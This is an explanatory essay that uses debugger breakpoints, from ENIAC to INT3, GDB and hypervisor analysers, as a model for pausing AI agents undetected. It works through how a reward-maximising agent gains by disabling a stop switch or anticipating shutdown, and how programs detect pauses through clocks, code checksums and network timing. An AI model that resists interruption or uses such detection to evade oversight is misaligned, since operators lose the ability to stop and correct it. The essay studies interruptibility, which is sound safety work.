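# Breakpoints a program does not notice, as a model for interrupting AI agents

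## Programs, learning agents and what it means to notice a pause

A breakpoint is a place or condition at which a running computer program stops so that a person can inspect it and then resume it. Programmers set breakpoints with a debugger, a tool that runs another program under their control, mostly to find errors. If a program prints a wrong total, the error usually occurred well before the last line, and stopping halfway through shows which numbers were already wrong. Once resumed, the program should compute what it would have computed without the stop.

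People who run AI agents want a similar power over them. An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions, step by step, toward a goal. Its actions often reach beyond the computer, such as moving a robot arm, sending a payment or editing someone's files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions whenever they need to, without the agent being able to tamper with the means of doing so. The same passage warns that a capable enough agent may resist or evade a shutdown to protect its goals. People debugging a payroll program don't have that worry, so the breakpoint is a useful standard of comparison. An interruption that met this standard would not change the agent's later behavior or teach it to avoid the next interruption.

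### Program state, and a cable pulled from ENIAC

A debugger has to preserve the program state, which is everything inside the machine that the program's next step depends on. On a present-day computer, this includes the contents of memory, the position in the code, and the registers, a small set of storage cells inside the processor that hold the numbers in immediate use. Past events affect the program only through this state. If a program has summed the first 400 rows of a table, its state holds the running sum and the number 400, but it need not record whether summing those rows took a second or a week.

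The technique is about as old as the electronic computer. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC for the US Army and showed it to the public in February 1946. At first it held no program in memory. Its programmers wired each computation by hand, with cables that carried a pulse from one unit to the next to start each unit on its part of the work. The Army's *A Report on the ENIAC* describes how to examine such a computation partway through. The operator unplugs the cable that would start the suspect part, leaving a gap, which the report calls a "break point". The operator then pushes a button to start the computation, which runs at full speed until it reaches the gap and stops. Next, the operator switches the machine's timing unit from continuous running to single steps, sends a new starting pulse into the line where the cable had been, and reads the neon lamps on the panels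 after each step.

Popular histories credit the invention to Betty Holberton, then Betty Snyder, one of the six women who first programmed ENIAC. The Army's definition of the term names nobody, and the historian Devin Short, in Portside's *Stop Here. And Look*, credits the ENIAC team as a whole. Snyder's colleague Jean Jennings recalls in Fritz's *The Women of ENIAC* that, on the night before the public demonstration, their program for the path of a shell kept computing after the shell should have hit the ground. Snyder fixed it the next morning by flipping one switch.

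Pulling a cable changed no stored number, but the next generation of machines kept the program in memory, as a list of numbers, and had no cable to pull. Short argues that only a built-in stop instruction could halt a program on these machines at any chosen point without changing anything in memory. Snyder asked for one when the mathematician John von Neumann was planning a machine of this type at Princeton. He saw no need for it and said so again a week later, but agreed when she told him that programmers sometimes make mistakes. Debuggers today often stop a program by replacing one of its instructions with another, which changes memory, so they have to hide the change.

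### Agents that learn from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program, and a debugger can stop it like any other, but the results of its actions change how it acts later. For example, an agent might control a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse. At each step, the agent receives a state, which here means a description of the robot's location, load and battery level. (The program state is instead the contents of the machine that runs the agent.) The agent chooses an action, such as turning left, and then receives the next state and a reward, a single number the designers use to mark success, such as 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward in the long run.

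"The long run" needs a definition, because rewards over an endless future can add up to infinity. The usual remedy is a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every further step of delay. The agent then maximises the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a delay of one step leaves a reward with 90 per cent of its value, and a delay of ten steps leaves it with about 35 per cent.

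Many agents keep a Q-value for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the total discounted future reward from taking that action in that state. After each step, the learning rule compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next, and moves the estimate part of the way toward that sum. Value therefore spreads backwards. Once the spot beside the delivery point has a high Q-value for stepping forward, the spot before it soon gets one too.

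According to *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent collects less reward if someone ends its trial early, and an ordinary learning rule therefore lowers the Q-values of the actions that led up to the stop. The agent comes to prefer other actions, including any that prevent the stop.

In one of the small test worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent can walk straight to its goal along a path where an interruption may hold it up. It earns a higher reward if it takes a longer route and steps on a button that disables the interruption.

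### Unnoticed, unlearned, unanticipated

Saying here that a program "notices" or "experiences" something does not imply that it is conscious. A program notices a pause if something later in the program depends on the pause. Even a heating controller that reads a clock can notice a pause in this sense.

A pause is unnoticed if the program's state and later inputs are the same as they would have been without it, because these determine the program's later behaviour. At each step, the program's output and next state depend only on its current state, x, and its input, u, by the definition of program state. The input includes everything that reaches the program from outside during the step: sensor readings, keystrokes, network messages, the time of day and draws from a random source. If the program resumes with the same x and receives the same u, it produces the same output and next state. The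 same reasoning applies to each later step for as long as the inputs agree.

The proof needs both halves of the condition. A debugger that restores every bit of memory satisfies only the first. If the program then reads the clock and gets a time an hour later than it would have without the pause, its inputs differ and its behaviour may differ too. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because changing a memory cell that the program never reads again does not affect its behaviour.

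Interruptions can also affect what an agent learns across many runs. An interruption is unlearned if it does not change the behaviour that the agent's training converges to. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong gave this idea its best-known form, safe interruptibility, in 2016. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates it to mean that an interrupted agent still learns a policy that would gather reward optimally if no interruption ever came again.

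An interruption is unanticipated if the agent has no information from which to predict it. Yudkowsky (2017) explains in *Interruptibility* that results about learning change only what happens after an actual interruption, so they do not address an AI that predicts its shutdown before anyone has ever shut it off.

The three tests are independent: an interruption can pass any two and fail the third. Suppose an operator tells an agent that its machine will halt at noon, then freezes the agent together with the simulated world it acts in, and restarts both exactly. State and later inputs are the same as they would have been without the halt. The agent loses no reward, so the halt does not affect training. But the agent had the information to predict the halt and could have acted on it beforehand.

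Suppose the operator freezes both in the same way, without notice, and a separate training program reads the logs after each run and gives a lower score to any run that took more than an hour by the wall clock. The agent doesn't anticipate the pause and finishes its run with no trace of it, but training still pushes later versions of the policy away from whatever tends to cause pauses.

For the remaining combination, suppose the warehouse robot is held still for a few steps while people and trolleys move around it, with a hidden coin toss deciding when. When the agent regains control, it sees a different view of the warehouse than it would have without the pause, so by the definition above it notices the pause. Whether it also learns from the pause depends on its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, updates each estimate as if the best available action will follow, whatever the robot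 actually does next. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes it as safely interruptible for that reason, and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds the condition that the agent must explore enough. Sarsa, a close relative that learns from the action the robot actually takes next, is not safely interruptible in its plain form.

In the wall clock case, whether the pause goes unnoticed depends on what counts as part of the agent. If the training program does, the clock reading is one of the agent's inputs, and the agent notices the pause because it changes that input. If an agent learns while it acts, and its learning rule and data are all inside the paused program, it cannot learn from a pause it does not notice. The two tests give different results only when something outside the paused program does the learning.

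### What a pause costs the agent

A pause can pass all three tests and still cost the agent reward. Let an agent earn a reward of 1 at every step, for ever, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its future is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the agent and its world stop together, whether for a minute or a year, the world takes no steps and no rewards come due during the pause. When they resume, the same series of rewards lies ahead, and it is still worth 10.

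The Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, assumes this arrangement. In the model, the world changes only when the agent acts, which *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) calls the "Implicit Pause-able Environment Assumption". The assumption suits a board game, where the pieces stay put while a player thinks. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) objects that it is wrong wherever the world keeps changing while the agent selects an action, and notes that one workaround is to pause the simulated world during the selection. That option is mostly unavailable outside a simulator.

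If only the agent is stopped, someone has to specify what the world does when no action arrives. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) recommends a preset default as the most general answer. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) also uses a default: the world advances by one frame at fixed intervals regardless of the agent, and a missing action is treated as a fallback, typically doing nothing. ENIAC had a mild version of the problem, since a pulled cable stopped only the units it fed, and a card reader already working on a card would have carried on. If the agent misses five steps and earns nothing during them, the next reward it can collect carries a weight of 0.9⁵. At the moment of the stop, its future is therefore worth 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9, which is 4.1 less than without the pause, and it is worth 0 if nobody ever resumes the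 agent.

The agent can fail to notice the five-step pause because every step in this world looks the same and gives the same reward. If the machine restores the agent's state exactly and the agent has no clock to read, its later inputs are the same as they would have been without the pause, and so is its behavior. By the agent's own measure, the pause still leaves it 4.1 worse off. That figure counts the missed steps when discounting later rewards. If a designer left those steps out of the sum and discounted only by the steps the agent takes, the total would be 10 again.

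If time is measured in the world's steps, an agent that could predict the pause would have a reason to prevent it. Suppose it can disable the stop switch by taking a detour of four steps without reward. Its future is then worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, compared with 5.9 if it accepts the pause. If the stop were permanent, a detour of any finite length would be worth taking, since even fifty steps without reward leave a future worth about 0.05, while the stop leaves 0. Yet a permanent stop is the only interruption that no agent can notice once it has happened, because the agent has no later steps that could depend on it.

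## Breakpoints that replace an instruction

A debugger that stops a program by replacing an instruction must later run the original instruction as if it had never been replaced. The details depend on the processor. Those below are for x86, the family of Intel and AMD processors found in most desktop computers and servers, and for GDB, the GNU project's free debugger, which is common on Linux.

### One breakpoint, byte by byte

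A processor's instructions are stored in memory as numbers, each one or more bytes long. Programmers write a byte as two digits in base 16, where A to F stand for 10 to 15, so 8B means 8 × 16 + 11, or 139. On x86 processors, the three bytes 8B 45 FC make the processor copy one of the program's local variables into a register. Suppose they occupy addresses 1000, 1001 and 1002, with the next instruction at 1003. A register called the instruction pointer holds the address of the next instruction to run.

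To set a breakpoint here, the debugger saves a copy of 8B and writes CC over it. CC is a complete instruction, INT3, which Intel (2023) documents for this use. When the processor executes INT3, it traps, meaning it interrupts the program and jumps to a routine in the operating system. The operating system stops the program and notifies the debugger, and the programmer can then look at the registers and memory.

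INT3 is one byte long, so after executing it the processor has moved the instruction pointer to 1001. If the program resumed there, the processor would execute 45 as a separate instruction. In 32-bit code, that instruction adds 1 to the register the program uses to find its local variables, so the program would access each of them one byte away from the right place. The debugger therefore subtracts 1 from the pointer and puts 8B back. It then switches the processor to single-step mode, which makes it trap again after one instruction. After the original instruction runs, the debugger writes CC again for the next visit, and the program continues at full speed.

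| Moment | Bytes at 1000–1002 | Instruction pointer |
|---|---|---|
| The program reaches the breakpoint | CC 45 FC | 1000 |
| INT3 has trapped | CC 45 FC | 1001 |
| The debugger has moved the pointer back and restored the byte | 8B 45 FC | 1000 |
| The original instruction has run | 8B 45 FC | 1003 |
| The debugger has written CC again | CC 45 FC | 1003 |

Intel calls the program's state at the trap "essentially unchanged", because INT3 affects no memory and no register apart from the pointer.

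According to GDB's *Setting Breakpoints*, GDB by default writes breakpoints into the program's memory only when the program resumes, and restores the original code as soon as the program stops. If GDB loses its connection during a stop, it leaves no INT3 for the program to run into later. This adds work at every stop, which can be slow when the program runs on a remote machine, so GDB also has a setting that leaves the breakpoints in place.

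The stop instruction is short because some x86 instructions are only one byte long. A two-byte stop instruction placed over one of these would also overwrite the start of the next instruction. If another part of the program jumped to that next instruction, the processor would start in the middle of the stop instruction. GDB's *Breakpoint Handling* therefore recommends the smallest instruction available.

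### Other threads and the missing breakpoint

Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that execute at the same time and share one memory. While 8B is back at address 1000, the breakpoint is missing for all of them. If thread B reaches the address while thread A is stepping over the instruction, B executes the original instruction without stopping, and a programmer who wanted to catch every visit gets no sign that one was missed.

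In GDB's default mode, a breakpoint in one thread stops all of them. To resume, GDB removes the breakpoint, steps that thread alone, reinserts the breakpoint and lets the other threads run. Blandy (2007) explained to GDB's other developers, in *Stepping off breakpoints in non-stop debugging mode*, that this would not work in the mode they were planning, in which the other threads keep running while the programmer inspects one.

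Displaced stepping, the method GDB adopted for that mode, leaves CC in place. GDB copies the original instruction, 8B 45 FC, to a scratch area, say at address 9000, sets thread A's instruction pointer to 9000 and single-steps the copy. The pointer is then 9003, so GDB subtracts 8000, and A continues from 1003. Thread B still hits the breakpoint whenever it reaches address 1000.

The copy does the same as the original because this instruction finds its data through a register, so its own location doesn't matter. A call instruction, however, stores the address of the instruction after it so that the program can return there later. A copy run at 9000 would store an address in the scratch area, and the debugger has to correct that address before the program uses it.

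The GDB developer Jacobowitz (2008) notes in *Displaced stepping just enable in non-stop mode* that GDB by default uses the memory at the program's starting point as the scratch area, and that this fails if the code there is in read-only memory. A comment in the GNU source code states the assumption that no thread will execute that code again after start-up. If the programmer has set a breakpoint inside the scratch area, GDB steps in place instead of using the copy.

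According to its manual, GDB by default uses displaced stepping only in the mode that needs it. For a long time, GDB allowed only one such step at a time in each program. This became a bottleneck on graphics processors, where thousands of threads can hit the same breakpoint together, and a later change removed the limit.

The Linux kernel has the same problem, because every processor runs its code. Its built-in facility, Kprobes, also writes INT3 over an instruction's first byte and single-steps a copy of the instruction. In *Kernel Probes (Kprobes)*, Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu say that stepping the original in place would be simpler, but that another processor could then "sail right past the probepoint".

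When the kernel hits a Kprobes breakpoint, a short routine supplied by the user records the needed data, and the kernel continues without waiting for a person to inspect it. On a typical processor of 2005, each hit took 0.5 to 1 microsecond, so a probe on a function that the kernel called a million times added 0.5 to 1 second. Where the surrounding code allows it, Kprobes replaces the breakpoint with a jump to the recording routine, which cuts the time per hit to about a tenth of a microsecond.

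### What the program can detect

The most direct evidence of an INT3 breakpoint is the changed byte. Some programs add up the bytes of their own code and compare the sum with a stored value, to find out whether anything has damaged or altered them. For the three bytes of the example, the sum should be

139 + 69 + 252 = 460.

CC is 204, so with the breakpoint in place the program gets

204 + 69 + 252 = 525.

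GDB's developers acknowledge that breakpoints can distort programs that examine themselves, but call the situation highly unusual. The distortion is also awkward to diagnose. Under its default settings, GDB restores 8B when the program stops, so a programmer who then adds up the bytes by hand gets 460.

The program gets 525 even if it never reaches address 1000, because setting the breakpoint changes the total whether or not the program pauses. The program can also compute the sum early, detect the wrong total and avoid address 1000, so the pause is no longer unanticipated. For this reason, some copy-protected and malicious programs search their own code for CC.

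Time also passes during the stop. A program that reads the clock before and after the breakpoint can measure the pause, and a long stop causes further clock problems, which belong with the discussion of saved programs. The programmer does not see every pause. GDB can attach a condition to a breakpoint, such as stopping only when a variable equals 10. GDB normally checks the condition itself, so the program halts each time it reaches the breakpoint, and GDB resumes it if the condition is false. The program may therefore halt thousands of times when the programmer sees only one stop.

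A pause can also affect threads that did not hit the breakpoint. Suppose a thread makes a system call, a request to the operating system, to sleep for ten seconds. Four seconds later, another thread hits a breakpoint. GDB has to stop the sleeping thread too, so it sends that thread a stop signal, which it later cancels. Jacobowitz (2003) explains that the thread never receives the signal, but that its system call still ends early. The call returns 6, the number of seconds left to sleep.

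GDB's *Interrupted System Calls* advises programmers to check whether a sleep call has returned early and, if so, to sleep for the remaining time. The rules for system calls permit an early return, so a carefully written program handles it. GDB also sets its own breakpoints to track threads as they start and end, and these can cut a call short even when the program does not appear to stop. In *Re: gdb, pthreads, and sleep*, Chastain (2003) quotes Jacobowitz as saying that version 2.6 of the Linux kernel restarts the sleep by itself, but that many other calls still end early.

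Some programs fail to resume correctly after a debugger stops them. A user reported on Red Hat Bugzilla that they had attached GDB to a program that was waiting on a semaphore, a counter that threads use to make each other wait. When the user typed "continue", the program quit with the error "Interrupted system call", although the user had changed none of its data.

Programs on other computers keep running while the debugged program is paused. If a server disconnects any client that is silent for thirty seconds, and a programmer pauses the client for a minute to read variables, the client will have lost its connection when it resumes. The debugger cannot bring the connection back by restoring the client's registers and memory, because the server has already closed its end.

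### Bugs that vanish under a debugger

These side effects matter most when the bug depends on timing. Suppose a program requests the day's sales from a database, does other work for 2 milliseconds, and then reads the answer without checking that it has arrived. The answer takes 5 milliseconds to arrive, so the program finds nothing, counts it as zero and prints a wrong total.

The programmer sets a breakpoint just before the program reads the answer. The database is on another computer, so it keeps running while the program is paused, and the operating system stores its answer. By the time the programmer resumes the program, the answer is waiting and the total is correct. When the programmer removes the breakpoint, the total is wrong again.

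Threads can produce the same effect without any outside computer. Suppose one thread adds 5 to a shared total of 10 and another adds 3. Each reads the total, adds its number and writes the result back. If both read 10 before either writes, one writes 15 and the other 13, and the later write overwrites the earlier one, so the total is wrong either way when it should be 18. If the programmer stops the second thread just before it reads and leaves the first running, the first writes 15. When the second resumes, it reads 15 and writes 18, so the bug does not appear.

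Programmers call such a bug a heisenbug, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, because trying to observe it changes it. Heisenbugs are a practical reason to prefer a brief automatic probe to stopping the program for inspection. A Kprobes hit delays the code by about a microsecond, while a person may take minutes. But even a microsecond can hide the collision between the two threads, since the gap between reading the total and writing it back may last only a few instructions.

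A debugger can also expose timing bugs. The program that quit over its semaphore did not allow for a call that ends early, so it could have failed the same way some day without GDB. The stop was useful to the programmer because it exposed this weakness, but it also changed what the program did.

### Hardware breakpoints

x86 processors can also watch for an address without any change to the code. The debugger writes the address 1000 into a debug register, and the processor compares each instruction's address with it. Intel specifies that the processor raises the alarm before it executes the instruction, so the pointer still reads 1000 and the debugger has nothing to move back or restore. To resume, it sets a flag that makes the processor ignore the breakpoint for one instruction. The flag affects only the thread that is resuming, so other threads still stop at 1000.

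The program that adds up its bytes now gets 460. An ordinary program cannot read the debug registers directly either, because x86 allows only the operating system to do that. Hardware breakpoints also work on code in read-only memory, where a debugger cannot write CC. They can also stop a program when it writes to a particular variable. The processor stops after the write, so the programmer sees the new value.

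x86 has only four debug registers for breakpoint addresses, but a large program has thousands of functions, and GDB has a command that sets a breakpoint on every one. Intel recommends INT3 to anyone who needs more breakpoints than the registers allow. On 32-bit x86, GDB cannot always determine in advance whether enough registers are free, so it may report a shortage only when the programmer tries to continue the program. A simulator can check each address in software, which avoids both the register limit and the need to change a byte of the program.

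Hardware breakpoints stop the program for as long as INT3 does, so they cause the same problems with clocks, other threads and servers. On some Intel processors, either kind of breakpoint can also change which code the program runs, even when no clock or server is involved. These processors support transactions, in which a group of memory changes takes effect all at once or not at all. If the processor hits a breakpoint partway through a transaction, it cancels the changes and, by default, jumps to fallback code that the programmer wrote for failed transactions. Intel has added a debugging mode that instead rewinds the program to just before the transaction and reports the breakpoint there, but the programmer still cannot see the half-finished work that the breakpoint was meant to show.

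### Whether the pause goes unnoticed

Outside a transaction, a hardware breakpoint meets the condition on state for an unnoticed pause, since the program resumes with the registers and memory it had when it stopped. An INT3 breakpoint doesn't meet it because it changes one byte of the program's code while it is in place, though this makes no difference to a program that never reads its own code. For a single stop, GDB can also delete the breakpoint as soon as the program reaches it, which restores the original code. Deleting it doesn't correct the total if the program has already added up its bytes and stored 525.

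Whether the condition on inputs holds depends mostly on the program. If the program has one thread, uses a file that nobody else is changing and never reads the clock, an hour's pause does not change its inputs. It prints the same total, and the pause goes unnoticed. Much everyday debugging involves programs like this, which is why programmers can usually trust what they see at a breakpoint.

The program with the database noticed its pause, because it read an answer that would not have been available without the pause. An AI agent that sends messages, queries websites or moves a robot through a busy warehouse depends at almost every step on inputs that can change during a pause, and a debugger cannot make the people and computers around the agent wait.

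## Breakpoints checked by a simulator or hypervisor

A debugger can stop more of a program's surroundings, including the clock, when the computer is itself a program, such as an instruction-set simulator. The simulator reads the instructions of another program, called the guest, and updates its own variables as a real processor would update its registers and memory. Engineers use simulators to test software for chips not yet manufactured and to run programs written for one type of processor on another.

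### The test inside the loop

The core of a simulator is a loop. It fetches the next instruction from the simulated memory, decodes it (works out which operation the bytes stand for and which data the operation uses) and executes it. The breakpoint test comes before the fetch:

```
repeat:
    if pointer is in breakpoints:
        wait for the programmer
    bytes = memory[pointer]            (fetch)
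    operation, data = decode(bytes)    (decode)
    execute(operation, data)           (execute, and move pointer on)
    clock = clock + 1
```

The simulator keeps the list of breakpoints separate from the guest's memory, instruction pointer and clock. Guest instructions cannot read the list, because every address in them refers to the simulated memory.

To set a breakpoint on the instruction 8B 45 FC at address 1000, the programmer adds 1000 to the list. The debugger writes nothing into the guest's memory, so a guest that adds up these three bytes still gets the correct total, 460. When the programmer resumes the guest, the loop fetches and runs the original instruction from its usual address. The debugger doesn't have to restore a byte first, so there is no interval in which another thread could run past the breakpoint. The list can hold any number of addresses, whereas an x86 processor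 has four debug registers. A condition on a breakpoint adds one comparison to the test.

Simulating a processor is slow because the simulator executes a dozen or more of its own instructions for each simple guest instruction. QEMU, a widely used free simulator, avoids much of this work by translating blocks of guest code into the host computer's own instructions and reusing the translations. When it simulates the processor this way, it still keeps its breakpoints outside the guest's memory.

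### A clock that counts instructions

An ordinary computer's clock keeps running while a programmer looks at variables, but the clock in the loop above is a variable that only the last line advances.

QEMU has a setting that makes each guest instruction take 2ᴺ nanoseconds of simulated time, where the user chooses N. With N = 3, an instruction takes 8 nanoseconds, so after 500,000 instructions the guest's clock reads 4,000,000 nanoseconds. If a programmer stops the guest there for an hour and resumes it, the clock reads 4,000,008 after the next instruction, as it would have without the stop.

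The guest's operating system stops too, so the pause doesn't cut a sleep call short as GDB did. If a thread has slept for four of its ten seconds when the programmer stops the guest, it sleeps for the remaining six after the guest resumes. The pause also preserves timing bugs, provided that the simulator orders the threads by its own count of steps rather than leaving the order to the host computer. Two threads that were about to overwrite each other's totals will then still do so after the pause.

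A user can still expose the guest to real time by accident. By default, QEMU's simulated calendar clock, which holds the date and time, follows the host computer's clock, so it keeps running while the guest is paused. Another QEMU setting ties the calendar clock to simulated time.

A pause meets both halves of the condition for going unnoticed if the guest gets all its inputs from inside the simulator and every clock it can read counts simulated time. Even if the guest constantly reads the time and checks its own code, it will compute what it would have computed without the pause. The Markov decision process assumes the same arrangement.

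### Where the simulation ends

Anything outside the simulator keeps running and can affect the guest even if nobody sets a breakpoint. The program in the earlier example asks a database for the day's sales, works for 2 milliseconds and reads the answer too early, because the database needs 5. If the program runs in a simulator that is ten times slower than a real computer, while the database runs on a real one, the program's 2 milliseconds of work take 20 by the wall clock. The database still answers after 5, or half a millisecond by the guest's clock. The program therefore reads the correct total, and the bug does not appear.

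IBM's engineers had this problem in the late 1960s with SIMMON, a system for testing software for the company's System/360 computers. Input and output events happened unnaturally early relative to the guest program's execution unless the engineers added a tool to delay them. This distortion was sometimes useful because it exposed errors in the code that handled input and output.

One remedy is to simulate the database as well and run both machines on the same simulated clock, so that a breakpoint in either stops both. This works for a test system that the engineers own, but not for a bank's server or a customer who gives up after waiting ten minutes for the program's reply. Simulating a robot's surroundings is a bigger task, which a later section covers.

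### Stopping a virtual machine from below

SIMMON had a second mode, about ten times faster than full simulation. The guest ran directly on the processor, and SIMMON took over only when hardware interrupted or when the guest attempted a privileged instruction, which the processor reserves for the operating system. Software that works this way is called a hypervisor. It runs beneath an operating system and gives it a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer.

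Modern Intel and AMD processors have built-in support for hypervisors. When certain events occur in the guest virtual machine, the processor stops running the guest and hands control to the hypervisor. This switch is called an exit. The whole guest, including its operating system, is then paused until the hypervisor resumes it. A hypervisor can therefore implement a breakpoint by arranging for an exit at the point where the guest should stop.

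The hypervisor also controls which physical memory each guest address maps to. *Virtual Breakpoints for x86/64* (Price, 2018) describes a research debugger, SPIDER, that uses this to hide ordinary INT3 breakpoints. When the processor executes code at address 1000, SPIDER directs it to a page that contains CC. When the guest reads the same address as data, SPIDER directs it to a clean page that contains 8B, so the guest's sum again comes to 460.

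Price points out two weaknesses. First, if the guest writes to its own code, SPIDER has to make the two pages match again, and it usually removes the breakpoint and falls back on slow emulation. Second, a programmer may set a breakpoint at the wrong address. If the breakpoint is at 1001, in the middle of the example instruction, the processor reads 8B CC FC. In 32-bit code, it decodes 8B CC as an instruction that copies one register to another and FC as a separate instruction, so the program goes wrong without stopping.

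Price's proposed alternative would do in hardware what the simulator's list does in software. Each page of memory with breakpoints would get a second page beside it, with one byte of breakpoint settings for each byte of the program. The processor would check these settings as it read an instruction and, if a breakpoint was set, stop before executing it. The program's memory would stay unchanged, so a breakpoint at a wrong address would do no damage. However, the design would have to be built into the processor, and the extra pages would take up memory.

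HyperDbg is a free hypervisor-based debugger that runs on existing processors and was first released for Windows in 2022. It checks a conditional breakpoint's condition inside the hypervisor, without handing control to a separate debugger each time the program reaches the breakpoint. In its developers' measurements, conditional breakpoints were about 1,300 times faster than in WinDbg, Microsoft's debugger for the Windows kernel.

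*MBEC, SLAT, and HyperDbg* (Ruytenberg and Karvandi, 2026), by two of HyperDbg's developers, describes a way to freeze one program without the operating system detecting it. Recent Intel processors let a hypervisor block ordinary programs from executing a page of memory while still allowing the operating system to execute it. HyperDbg applies this restriction to the chosen program. Each time the operating system gives the program a turn, its attempts to run the next instruction cause exits to the hypervisor and make no progress until the turn ends. The operating system's records show the program running normally.

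The developers call this "time freeze debugging", but only the program stops, and the operating system keeps running. The program can measure how long it was stopped unless the hypervisor also adjusts the clock. Ruytenberg and Karvandi call the technique "highly stealthy", a stronger claim than their general remark that hypervisors leave relatively few traces.

### What an undetectable debugger requires

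Much of this research comes from people who study malicious software. Many malicious programs check for signs of a debugger and, if they find any, exit or behave harmlessly, so the analyst doesn't learn what they do on a victim's computer.

Dinaburg, Royal and colleagues (2008), in *Ether*, gave a formal definition of a debugger that avoids this. (They call it an analyser, since it mostly records what a program does.) Let E be everything around a program P, including the operating system, the hardware and the inputs from outside. Let A be the same environment with the analyser added. The trace T(P, E) is the ordered list of instructions that P executes in E. The analyser is transparent if and only if

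T(P, E) = T(P, A) for every program P.

The proof has two directions. If a program could detect the analyser, it could then execute different instructions, and the traces would differ. If no program can detect it, everything visible to the program is the same at each step, so the next instruction is the same too. This is similar to the argument about unnoticed pauses, and it relies on the same assumption that outside inputs don't change when the analyser is present. The proof builds in this assumption by counting those inputs as part of the environment.

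Dinaburg and colleagues derive five requirements from the definition:

- The analyser has higher privilege than the program can ever obtain, so that the program cannot inspect or alter it.
- Any side effect of the analyser is visible only through operations that the analyser can intercept, and it can then return the answer the program would have received without it.
- Each ordinary instruction does exactly what it does without the analyser.
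- When an instruction calls on the operating system or triggers an error, the results and the next instruction are also the same.
- Every reading of the time is the same.

To meet the last requirement, the analyser must falsify the clock readings the program receives. Suppose a request to the operating system takes 5 microseconds without the analyser and 30 with it. The analyser must subtract 25 microseconds from every later clock reading, and more as further delays add up. Intel's processors can automatically add a correction to each reading of their cycle counter. The correction is easy to calculate if the analyser runs the operating system's own routine plus some extra work, because it can time the extra work. If it replaces the routine, it has no measurement of how long the original would have taken.

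Full simulators have complete control over the guest, which meets the requirements about privilege and side effects. The requirement about instructions is harder, because a simulator has to imitate all of a modern processor's thousands of details, some of them undocumented. Dinaburg and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee a perfect imitation, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same. That argument goes too far, since someone could still prove one particular simulator correct, but it was right about the simulators of 2008. The researchers found at least three groups of malicious programs that did not run properly in QEMU, and one group, with 442 samples, froze the whole simulated operating system.

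Ether is an analyser built as a hypervisor that lets the guest's instructions run on the real processor. At its most detailed level, it forces an exit after every instruction and hides the setting that causes the exits. Its developers collected 25,118 malicious samples between January and March 2008 and identified the packers that criminals had used to disguise them, to learn which ones Ether had to withstand. Packers compress or encrypt a program's code, and many also check for debuggers.

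Ether recovered the hidden code from test programs for all 15 packer configurations. Renovo, which runs the guest in a simulator, recovered it for 12, and PolyUnpack, which works from inside the guest's operating system, recovered it for 6. In another test, the researchers recorded their own program's requests to the operating system. Ether again succeeded with every packer, while two rival services each failed on a few.

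These results show that Ether defeated the checks in common use in early 2008. Nobody had written those checks to detect Ether, so the results are weak evidence about a program whose author knows how Ether works. Ether also slowed the guest. Even when it recorded only requests to the operating system, text editing ran 72 per cent slower and web pages displayed 36 per cent slower, although a virus scan slowed by less than 1 per cent. Stopping after every instruction slowed the guest far more, and the researchers recommended it only for examining a program after an incident.

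### Whether full transparency is possible

Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (2007), a year before Ether, that no hypervisor could pass for real hardware under close inspection. Some of them worked at the hypervisor makers VMware and XenSource. A hypervisor is compatible if ordinary software runs on it correctly, and its makers work hard to achieve this at high speed. They have no reason to remove the many differences from real hardware that ordinary software ignores.

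Some of the differences are in the virtual hardware itself. VMware's virtual machines always had the same old Intel motherboard, even when they also had two AMD processors and an amount of memory that the board could not have held. Other differences arise because the hypervisor takes up some of the memory and the processor's caches. Timing also differs. Virtual machines are slower, but a device that takes a hundred processor cycles to respond on real hardware may take a single cycle when it exists only in software.

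Slowing the guest's clock hides a uniform delay, but a program can also compare the speeds of two operations, and a hypervisor slows some operations far more than others. To get every comparison right, the hypervisor would have to simulate the whole machine cycle by cycle. In 2007, Garfinkel and colleagues put the slowdown from such simulation at about 25,000 times, which would stretch an hour of the program's work to nearly three years. They put the slowdown for simulators that only compute the right results at about 10 times.

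A program with a network connection can detect even a perfect simulation. Nearly any message from outside can serve as a clock, and the hypervisor cannot control the sender's clock. Hiding the simulation from local clocks makes it easier to detect this way, because the hiding takes time and so widens the gap between the guest's clock and clocks outside.

Dinaburg and colleagues concede this point. Their conference slides list clocks on the network among the ways to detect Ether, with the comment "Nothing we can really do". Ether is meant to hide the analyser but not the virtual machine, so the guest may recognise that it is running in one. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and both expect that recognising a virtual machine will matter less as more ordinary computing moves onto virtual machines. Malicious software that did not run on them would lose a large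 share of its victims. Similarly, cloud companies routinely rent out virtual machines, so an AI agent that detects one has learned little about whether anybody will pause it.

Guri (2025) proves in *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* that no hypervisor can be perfect, which he defines as preserving all the behaviour of every program and adding no delay. A program could not detect a perfect hypervisor, because the program would observe the same results at the same times as on the bare machine. But the guest could install a second copy of the hypervisor inside the first, a third inside the second, and so on. If each copy needs at least 100 megabytes and the machine has 16 gigabytes, memory runs out after at most about 160 copies. The hypervisor then fails to be perfect, because either the next copy doesn't start, which the guest can observe, or the hypervisor spends time concealing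 the shortage.

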